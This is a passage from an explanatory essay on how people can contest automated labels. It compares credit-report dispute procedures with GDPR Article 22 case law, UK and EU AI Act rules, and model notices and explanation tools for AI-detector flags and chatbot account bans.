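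Neither sample represents the country. The 5,858 people in the 2021 study were volunteers, as Consumer Reports acknowledged, and people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. Nobody checked whether the errors they reported were real. Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think* reports that only 3,200 of the 4,300 participants in 2024 could obtain their reports, so the 44% leaves out everyone who failed the security questions or got an error message. A nationally representative survey by Consumer Reports in October 2023 found that only 11% of people who had ever checked their report had spotted an error. That may be too low, because people answered from memory and many check casually. The rise in account errors from 11% to 27% between the two volunteer studies isn't good evidence that files got worse, since Consumer Reports recruited the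 second group with a partner organisation.

### Half a minute per item

In 2021, TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, had 171 workers answering disputes that covered 38 million items, according to ProPublica. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or 32 seconds per item in a 2,000-hour working year. TransUnion would have needed nearly 3,200 workers to spend even ten minutes on each item, reading the letter and comparing it with the file.

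The real pace was probably slower, because one letter can dispute a dozen items and software can settle many disputes before any worker sees them. Even if software had settled nine out of ten items, though, workers would have had only about five minutes for each of the rest. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since added staff but wouldn't say how many.

With so little time, accepting the furnisher's answer is easiest, and NCLC compares the bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant". The CFPB found a similar pattern at Equifax, which agreed to a consent order (a legally binding settlement with the regulator) in January 2025. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) summarises the CFPB's findings that Equifax accepted furnishers' answers even when they were illogical or contradicted its own data, that its automated process left out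 legitimate documents, and that some people who disputed online had no way to describe the problem properly. The order requires Equifax to review what consumers send and to identify furnishers that answer disputes badly.

The CFPB also sued Experian that month. According to the law firm Goodwin, the agency alleges that Experian failed to pass on disputed information to furnishers in more than two million cases and missed the investigation deadline more than 100,000 times. Experian denies wrongdoing, and the case was still open in early 2026.

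Consumers who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes how the company responded. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counted replies identical or nearly identical to ones the bureaus had used more than 1,000 times. Thousands of people may have the same problem, so a stock reply doesn't prove neglect, but it is harder to excuse when a person has sent specific evidence. All three bureaus told Sheppard they had verified the debt, and none addressed her documents.

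### Why relief fell in 2025

When a bureau settles a complaint in the consumer's favour, it reports the complaint to the CFPB as closed with relief, which usually means it changed the file. ProPublica found that Experian granted relief for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October it was granting relief about half as often as before. The number of complaints Equifax closed with relief mostly kept up with the number it received.

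During the same period the new administration stopped most of the CFPB's work. The agency froze investigations, tried to dismiss most of its staff and dropped several enforcement cases, including one against TransUnion. In July 2024 it had also approved an action against TransUnion over disputes, but it never brought the case. Chi Chi Wu, who directs consumer reporting at NCLC, told ProPublica that only lawsuits and regulators make the bureaus try. The contrast with Equifax supports her view, since Equifax was the only one of the three bureaus under a new order to fix its dispute process.

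Three companies are a small sample, though, and the order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. The CFPB reads the figures differently. It says that the bureaus applied the closure categories inconsistently, which makes their rates hard to compare, and that the number of complaints closed with non-monetary relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. That is an increase of about 60%, but Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that complaints to the agency about all products more than doubled, from 3.2 million to 6.6 million. So the average complainant's chance of relief probably fell.

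Inconsistent categories may explain part of Experian's drop, but not why TransUnion's rate held steady for several years and then halved within a few months. TransUnion attributes the drop to a new process that sends complaints from third parties to an internal channel if they have too little documentation. The results of that channel are not public.

A relief rate, like an overturn rate, depends partly on who complains. If most of the new complaints were bogus, even a careful bureau's relief rate would fall. The bureaus say their rates fell for this reason.

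### Bulk disputes

Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports, and some challenge true entries because the verify-or-delete rule may get them deleted anyway. If a lender fails to answer 5% of disputes in time, a firm that disputes the same accurate entry in five separate months has a 23% chance of getting it deleted at least once. The lender can have the entry put back by certifying that it is accurate, but it may not bother for an old debt. Congress addressed part of the problem by letting furnishers ignore disputes that a credit repair firm prepares and sends to them directly, and dismiss direct disputes that merely repeat an earlier one.

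Sending disputes has also become much easier. Monthly complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin. The CFPB blames credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can act on a person's behalf. Experian argued in a letter to the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate.

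The flood of complaints is almost certainly real, but it doesn't fully explain the fall in relief. People can complain about several companies in one session, so Equifax presumably faced much the same flood. It may have coped by granting relief to some bogus complaints, but the published data don't show whether it did.

A bureau that filters out bulk disputes can mislabel the people who send them. TransUnion answered Sheppard's certified letter with a postcard stating that it believed she had not sent the letter. The CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods of spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns. In an earlier report, the CFPB noted that consumers may authorise someone to complain for them, yet the bureaus often failed to give a substantive response when they suspected a third party. Goodwin describes software that rejects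 batches of complaints because they share phrases. Such software could mistake an honest person who copied a sample letter, such as the one the FTC publishes, for a credit repair firm.

Such a filter can look accurate and still shut out many people with genuine disputes. Suppose 800,000 of a million disputes are bogus, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly discards 5% of the genuine ones. It discards 770,000 disputes, and 10,000 of those, or 1.3%, are genuine. The bureau can truthfully report that nearly all the disputes it discarded were bogus, even though one in twenty people with a genuine dispute gets no investigation.

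The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Early in 2026, a week after receiving a letter from the bureaus' lobbying group, it added three notices that people must click through before filing. They warn that a bureau may ignore anyone who hasn't already disputed the entry with it directly. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the agency announced wider changes on 24 June. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and anyone acting for someone else must declare it. A new manual standardises how companies classify their responses. The agency is also considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who skipped the direct dispute.

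Two-factor checks should stop some bots with little inconvenience to real people. Requiring a direct dispute first also fits the Act, which obliges the regulator to forward complaints from people who appear to have used that route. But somebody has to establish whether they did, and the records conflict. About 90% of complainants said they had already disputed the entry, according to the CFPB's 2025 report. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed one at least as often as consumers reported one. Either many complainants were wrong, or two of the bureaus fail to recognise disputes they received. If the bureaus are at fault, the proposed option would let a bureau with poor records send back complaints from people who had followed the rules.

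### Disputes over facts and disputes over legal status

Some disputes are about a plain fact, such as whether a payment arrived on time. Others are about whether the consumer legally owes the money. Many American courts have excused bureaus from resolving these legal disputes, reasoning that a bureau is not a court.

Consumer Reports describes two appeals decided in 2023. In *Sessa v. TransUnion*, a woman argued that, under the terms of her car lease, she did not owe the nearly $20,000 shown in her credit file. The trial court sided with TransUnion, which had accurately repeated what the leasing company reported. The appeals court sent the case back. It held that a consumer can sue over any inaccuracy that is "objectively and readily verifiable", and that the trial court still had to decide whether TransUnion's procedures were reasonable.

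*Milgram v. JPMorgan Chase* went the other way. An employee had opened a credit card in Milgram's name, run up tens of thousands of dollars on it and paid the monthly bills from Milgram's bank accounts. The employee was later convicted of identity theft and fraud. Chase still treated the debt as Milgram's, reasoning that the regular payments had given the employee "apparent authority", a legal doctrine that can bind people to acts they seemed to allow. The appeals court held that consumers can sue furnishers only for unreasonable investigations, not for inaccurate information, and that Chase's investigation had been reasonable. Under this ruling, a wrong entry can stay on a credit report even if a reasonable investigation fails to correct it.

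NCLC objects that the Act doesn't exempt legal questions, so a bureau that can't tell whether someone owes a debt can't verify it and should delete the entry. The bureaus can answer that anyone could then clear their file by raising a legal argument that a clerk can't resolve. But deletion removes the entry and leaves the debt, so a lender that is sure of its case can still sue and let a judge decide. The objection is strongest when a document has already settled the question. Whether Sheppard owed her former husband's loan may sound like a legal matter, but the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she did not.

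### What carries over to AI labels

Much of the timetable would work for AI flags and bans with few changes. A university could tell an accused student which detector produced the score and supply a copy of its output, much as a lender's notice directs an applicant to the bureau's report. An AI company could answer appeals within 30 days and adopt the reinsertion rule, so that the same classifier couldn't ban a restored account again over the same conversations unless a named employee certified the ban.

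The failures of credit disputes would carry over to these appeals too. Orion Newby's professor and university each relied on the other's judgment about a Turnitin score, much as a credit bureau accepts a furnisher's answer. An appeal form that reduces a student's drafts to a ticked box would lose the evidence, as a dispute code does. An AI company would also face its own flood of appeals, because banned spammers and fraudsters can use chatbots to write them.

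The verify-or-delete rule is the hardest part of the credit dispute process to apply to AI-use flags. A lender can verify a debt by finding a record outside the credit file, such as a signed contract or a payment history. No such record shows that an essay is AI-written, and the detector company has only the text and a score. If the company could verify a flag by running the detector again, nearly every flag would stand, because the same software would usually return the same result. Requiring it to prove who wrote the essay would remove every disputed flag, including the correct ones, because it could never do so. The rule can work only if the university must find some evidence besides the score.

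Misuse flags are easier to check, since an AI company may hold a log of what the user typed and what the model answered. The log can show that the account asked how to extract a television's firmware (its built-in software). It can't show whose television it was, or whether the request amounts to "cyber abuse". This resembles a dispute over legal status, where both sides agree on what happened but not on what to call it. If AI companies adopted the exemption that courts have given credit bureaus, they could refuse to consider many of the strongest appeals.

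## When Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest a decision only if software made it alone and it has serious consequences. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, including foreign companies that offer services in the EU. American credit law, by contrast, lets people dispute an entry in their file whether a clerk or a computer produced it.

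### The tests in order

1. Is there a decision?

2. Is the decision "based solely on automated processing"? This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour, reliability or finances.

3. Does it have a legal effect on the person, or affect them in a "similarly significant" way?

4. If the answer to all three is yes, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

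5. Are the safeguards there? An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person bring in a human, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same.

Article 22 gives no right to contest unless the case meets all of the first three tests. If it does and no exception applies, the person has a stronger claim than a right to contest, because the organisation should never have made the decision that way. The EU's top court calls this rule a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if nobody complains.

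Article 22 also bars these decisions from resting on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so a classifier that reads conversations can easily break this rule. Under Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, such decisions should not concern children. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so a school that punished a 15-year-old on a detector's score alone would be going against the law's stated purpose without necessarily breaking it.

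### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answers national courts' questions about EU law, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

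The CJEU held that computing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The score was solely automated because software produced it, whatever the lender's staff did afterwards. The effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

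The strongest reason for the ruling is that it closes a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Orion Newby fell into a similar gap between his professor and the integrity office. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by Boardman and Lölfing, points out that since the ruling, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the maker of the score.

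The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law, and its ruling did not get the woman her loan.

The ruling doesn't define "draws strongly". Measuring how often the decision-maker follows the score can mislead. If 9% of a detector's flags are wrong, a university that investigates every flag carefully will still uphold 91% of them, while one that never investigates will uphold 100%. Both figures are high, but only the second university lets the detector decide. The CJEU also describes the score as playing a "determining role", which is a more useful test. A court can then ask what other evidence the university had, and whether it would have reached the same finding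 without the score.

### How much a human has to do

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 5,945 of a million accounts. Staff could click through these in about 50 hours at 30 seconds each, and the company could then say that a human had made every decision.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud as solely automated, although Uber said a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021. The appeal court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had made the decisions remotely without giving the drivers a hearing. It ordered Uber to explain the deactivations and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the explanation.

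On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in allocating work. A fraud score like this is similar to a misuse flag because the person may never see it, but it changes what they are offered.

Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 similarly require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. This standard is sensible, but people outside the organisation can rarely check whether a reviewer met it. The Uber drivers needed years of litigation to establish what the Kraków team had done.

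Better enforcement also can't remove the limit set by the word "solely", because Article 22 is meant to protect people from being judged by machines, not from wrong judgments in general. If a professor reads a flagged essay carefully, interviews the student and wrongly concludes that they cheated, Article 22 gives the student no right to contest the decision, because a human made it. A student whose professor merely copied the score into a form is in a stronger legal position, although both students are innocent and face the same penalty.

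### What counts as a serious effect

Losing a job or a loan clearly qualifies, and smaller losses can too. In the Austrian case described below, a phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month, and the CJEU ruled on the assumption that Article 22 applied.

The Amsterdam District Court went further in July 2024, in a case about the social network X. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, shared a post about the European Commission's plans to detect child abuse images online. X's software apparently misclassified the post as child abuse material and made his account harder to find. He learned of this from other users, not from X. X regarded the restriction as minor because he could still log in and post. The court held that the restriction affected him significantly because he used the account for his work, and that X owed him information about the automated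 decision. He also won under the EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

The same penalty can therefore meet the test for one person and not for another. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays loses little when the account closes, while a programmer who depends on it for client work may lose their income. An organisation that closes accounts automatically usually can't tell these users apart, so the safest course is to give both a way to contest the closure.

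### What explanation the organisation owes

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU ruled on what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The woman who was refused the phone contract, called CK in the judgment, had failed an automated credit check by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information the company gave her suggested that she had very good credit, and its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, and the ruling became final. Vienna's city authorities then refused to enforce it because they thought the company had already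 met its obligations, although it had told CK nothing more.

CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges of data that received the same value
- a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result

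The CJEU held that Article 15 gives a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because few people could use it. The person must be able to tell which of their data the software used. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to explain how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

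This last suggestion would tell CK that a different address would have got her the contract, which helps her with recourse but doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues identify this weakness in such explanations. But the CJEU also ties the right to an explanation to the right to contest, saying that people can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company would arguably fall short of the ruling if it offered only a hypothetical change and left the customer unable to argue that the result was mistaken.

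An organisation that wants to withhold information it claims is secret must now give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access wherever trade secrets were at stake. An AI company could reasonably fear that publishing the triggers of its misuse classifier would help hackers avoid them. Under this ruling, it could make that argument privately to a regulator, but it couldn't simply refuse.

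In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate reasons to people who asked why it had automatically rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit.

Some of these rights apply even when Article 22 doesn't. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data and have factual errors corrected, regardless of how the organisation made its decision. Correction would help a borrower whose file contains a stranger's debts. It helps less when a university flags a student for AI use, because the entry "detector score: 92%" is accurate if the detector produced that score, and the student is objecting to what the university inferred from it.

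### Three labels put through the tests

| Test | Detector score a teacher relies on | Flag that closes an account without human review | Warning with no further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision? | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Solely automated? | Only if the teacher adds nothing of substance, or the score determines the result | Yes | Yes |
| Serious effect? | Likely if it costs a course or a place | Likely if the account matters for work or money | No |
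| Exception? | National law, or a contract with a private university | Possibly the contract | Not needed |
| Right to contest under Article 22? | Sometimes | Yes, if an exception makes the closure lawful | No |

The detector score is the hardest of the three cases. An essay is personal data if the university knows who wrote it, and the CJEU ruled in 2017 that exam scripts are personal data. A student could cite SCHUFA to argue that a score that nearly always leads to a finding of guilt is already a decision. But SCHUFA kept its own files and sold scores to many lenders, whereas a detection company typically checks essays on a university's instructions, so a court might well conclude that Article 22 binds only the university. The student would then have to show that the teacher's own judgment was symbolic. That would be easy if the teacher wrote only "Turnitin scored this 100%", but Article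 22 probably wouldn't apply if the teacher also compared the essay with the student's earlier work, even carelessly.

The automatic account closure passes the first three tests as long as the account matters enough to the customer. The company will probably rely on the contract exception and say that it can't police millions of accounts by hand. That justifies using software to find suspicious accounts, but it doesn't show that software must also close them. At ten minutes per case, staff could check all 5,945 flags in the earlier example in about 1,000 hours, or one month's work for six people. If automatic closure isn't necessary and no law authorises it, the ban is unlawful. If it is necessary, the company owes the customer a human reviewer and a chance to contest the ban. OpenAI told the cybersecurity recruiter that it would consider no further requests. That reply would be hard to defend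 in either case unless a human had really examined the ban.

Recital 71 mentions automated decisions for fraud monitoring and for protecting "the security and reliability of a service". But it treats them as decisions that EU or national law may expressly authorise, so a company can't rely on the recital alone.

A warning fails the test of serious effect unless it later counts towards a penalty. If an AI company closes any account that collects three warnings, for example, each warning helps to determine a serious decision, and by the third the customer needs to be able to contest the first two. The same applies if the company passes the warning to another business that refuses customers because of it, which is close to what SCHUFA did.

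### The United Kingdom's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version's Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force in February 2026.

Under the new rules, organisations may generally make serious decisions by software alone, without needing a contract, a law or consent to justify them. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about any serious decision made by software alone and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

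British and European rules give a person who has already been banned much the same rights. Both let the customer demand human intervention and contest the closure. The British claim is simpler because the right doesn't depend on which exception the company relies on. But British customers can no longer argue that the company should never have automated the decision, which is often the more powerful argument because it can change the system for everybody. UK ministers can also pass regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, so a later government could widen or narrow the right without a new Act.

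### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22 because they are not based solely on automated processing. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, even if a human took the final step. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

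Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives no right to contest, and it covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes credit scoring and software that detects forbidden behaviour by students "during tests", which clearly covers exam surveillance but perhaps not an AI-use detector run on homework. It doesn't include closing chatbot accounts for misuse.

Article 86 came under the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved simplification measures that postpone the main duties for systems on the list to December 2027, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The delay applies to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the delayed chapter also contains the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an organisation could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December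 2027. Until a court rules on the point, a rejected borrower would do better to cite Article 15 of the GDPR.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data and AI laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

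The Commission wanted to turn the right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The conditions were the three existing exceptions, except that a decision could now be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An AI company would no longer have had to explain why its staff couldn't check 5,945 flags. The proposal kept the existing safeguards, so the banned customer could still have contested the account closure.

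The argument for the change is legal certainty. A human could in principle decide any loan application or account closure, so a strict reading of "necessary" might make the contract exception almost unusable. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's European association, welcomed the package but called it largely an administrative clean-up. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports that industry wanted more changes, and sooner, while digital rights groups thought the package went too far.

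The argument against the wider exception is that it would cover nearly every consumer service, because nearly all of them involve a contract. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber's drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work, which an employer could try to portray as abuse.

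The limit on access requests would probably harm people contesting a label more than the new wording of Article 22 would. The new wording would make more automated decisions lawful but keep the procedure for challenging them. Without access to their data, people may never learn that there is something to challenge.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, did not want the new Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped both this change and a narrower definition of personal data, which EDRi welcomed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council for moving much of what was left of the GDPR reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance in a later draft.

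The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to the German-language news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and cyber incident reporting, and mentions no change to Article 22. That fits with the early deletion, though a news summary could easily omit a small amendment.

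The most disputed part of the October text concerns AI. The privacy group noyb's statement *AI* (2026) argues that the text would let companies process almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent. If that reading is right, an AI company could more easily justify scanning old conversations for signs of misuse, but it would still have to satisfy Article 22 before its software closed an account based on the results.

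The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. In June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses. Rudl expects the Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. In the meantime, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

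## Telling people enough to answer

People can answer a label only if they know what it is and what it rests on. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review moderation on Facebook and Instagram, published its first decision on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It upheld the ban because the account holder had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The case drew more than 750 public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Because these commenters had a grievance, their comments can't show how many bans were mistaken, but they do show what people lack when they try to appeal.

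### What a notice should contain

A usable notice gives the person seven things:

- the label itself
- the rule the organisation applied, quoted rather than paraphrased
- the item or conduct it relied on, such as a particular essay or conversation, with dates
- the kind of evidence, such as a software score, a complaint or an employee's reading of the material
- the effect, including whether the penalty applies during an appeal
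- the deadline for replying
- how to reply, and what sort of evidence could change the result

Organisations most often leave out the kind of evidence they relied on, which affects how someone can sensibly reply. Someone labelled by software alone can ask for a person to read the material, while someone labelled after a complaint may need to explain a quarrel. The Oversight Board wants platforms to explain the reasons for a ban, how to appeal it, and the role of automation and any government request. SMEX, a digital rights group that made a submission in the case, also wants Meta to explain in each of its policies when a violation can cause someone to lose their account.

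Even a complete notice doesn't help someone who can't act on it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for rating how open a system is to challenge. The scale includes ten yes-or-no questions about practical access, including the languages available, fee waivers, help with the process and fixed times for a decision.

An organisation must also plan for notices when it builds the system. If the software doesn't record which conversation it scored and which version of the model scored it, nobody can supply those facts later. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a doctoral thesis on AI tools used by judges, similarly argues that courts should secure the means to explain a tool while it is still in development, because some models are hard to explain and developers guard their trade secrets.

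### One flag, two notices

Suppose an AI company suspends a customer who has been repairing a television. A bad notice might read:

> We have deactivated your account for cyber abuse, which violates our usage policies. You may appeal using the form on our website.

The customer learns the label and the penalty but can reply only with a general denial. Some real notices are no more informative. A Facebook user's comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) describes a notice in which Meta told him that it had disabled the account and that his request for review had been unsuccessful.

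A good notice of the same flag might read:

> On 4 March at 14:10 we suspended your account and labelled it "cyber abuse". Section 3.2 of our usage policy forbids "seeking access to a device or network without its owner's permission". In two conversations, on 2 and 3 March, you asked how to get past the login on a television's service port and copy its firmware. We attach both conversations and relied on nothing else. Software flagged them and an employee then read them. We do not know who owns the television. You cannot use the service while we consider your reply. We have frozen your $212 of credit, but you can still download your files. If we do not hear from you by 3 April, we will close the account that day and refund the credit. You can reply to this email in any language. A receipt or a photograph of the television would help. If you tell us that someone else used your account, we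 will check the login records. Someone who took no part in this decision will answer within ten days.

The most useful sentence in the second notice is the company's admission that it doesn't know who owns the television, because it shows the customer which fact is in dispute. The notice leaves out the score, the threshold and the phrases that triggered the classifier, but the customer doesn't need them to reply.

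### What explanation tools show

Researchers have mostly worked on a different kind of disclosure, an account of how the software reached its score. One of the two main techniques is the counterfactual explanation, in which a program alters the case until the decision changes, then reports an altered version that stays close to the original. The television owner might learn that the account would have stayed open without the question about the login.

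A feature attribution shows how much each part of the input raised or lowered the score. LIME, a common tool, makes many copies of a text with some words masked, runs each copy through the detector and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights show which words affected the score for texts close to the original. SHAP, another tool, estimates a word's average effect across different combinations of the other words. A related method, Anchors, produces a rule, for example that a detector nearly always labels a text "AI" when certain words appear together.

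*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people understand AI-text detectors. The researchers recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. Each participant saw a detector's verdicts on one set of texts and predicted its verdicts on a second set. Participants then studied explanations for the first set and predicted the second set again.

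| Explanation shown | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% |

Only the drop for LIME was statistically significant, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three. When the researchers ran LIME repeatedly on the same text, its explanations agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, so a student and a university could get different explanations of the same verdict. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users. The detectors were early ones, the texts were at most 150 words long, and the study measured understanding rather than success on appeal. Still, someone who can't tell how a detector behaves after seeing an explanation is unlikely to win an appeal with that explanation.

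Newer detectors have built-in explanations. *NotAI.AI* (2026) ranks the features behind a verdict and lets users subtract some of them to see an adjusted probability. The adjusted figure is calculated from the original explanation, without running the detector on a changed text, and an on-screen warning says not to read it as a prediction. A student therefore can't use it to show that the detector would have cleared a slightly different essay.

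*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a detector that marks the passages it treats as signs of AI or human writing. A student can then respond to specific passages, for example by showing that a marked sentence also appears in their handwritten notes. But a clear explanation can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Pudasaini and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely used explanations to check whether detectors recognise authorship or only the style of a particular dataset.

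### Errors near the case

Even if an explanation reveals something absurd, it shows only that the model gets at least one similar case wrong, not necessarily the contested one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors.

One of their counterexamples adapts easily to misuse flags. Suppose x, a number between 0 and 1, measures how suspicious an account's conduct is, and the true probability of abuse equals x. The company flags an account when its model's estimate of that probability is above 0.5. But the model wrongly estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it flags accounts with x between 0.25 and 0.75 and misses the most suspicious ones.

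Suppose a company flags a customer whose true probability of misuse is 0.7, which is above its threshold. The counterfactual explanation is that she would not have been flagged at 0.76, and an attribution shows that more suspicious conduct would have lowered her score. She can fairly call this absurd, but the evidence still warranted her flag. The company's mistake is that it doesn't flag customers at 0.76.

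The earlier example of the larger loan comes from a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on a public set of 1,000 real German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted her at 1,382. In a test, it classified 68% of applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, the share of good borrowers.

### Three grounds that warrant reversal

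The three grounds on which Freiesleben and colleagues would reverse a decision all apply to AI labels, though with different force.

Training a detector involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a company could have ended up with any of many detectors that are about equally accurate but disagree on some texts. Suppose it trains 20 detectors, and 13 of them flag a student's essay while seven don't. Seven are wrong if the essay warrants a flag and 13 are wrong if it doesn't, so a detector picked at random from the 20 has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this essay.

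That minimum is the smaller of two shares, so it can't exceed 50%. Disagreement among the models can therefore show that a verdict depended on luck, but not that the student is probably innocent. Whether it justifies reversing the verdict depends on how much doubt the university accepts when it punishes someone. Agreement proves little if the company trains only a few models. If one in ten possible detectors would clear the essay, there is a 59% chance that all five models in a set would flag it. Rival products can't substitute for extra models, so the company has to train them itself, and it shouldn't choose them with the student's essay in mind.

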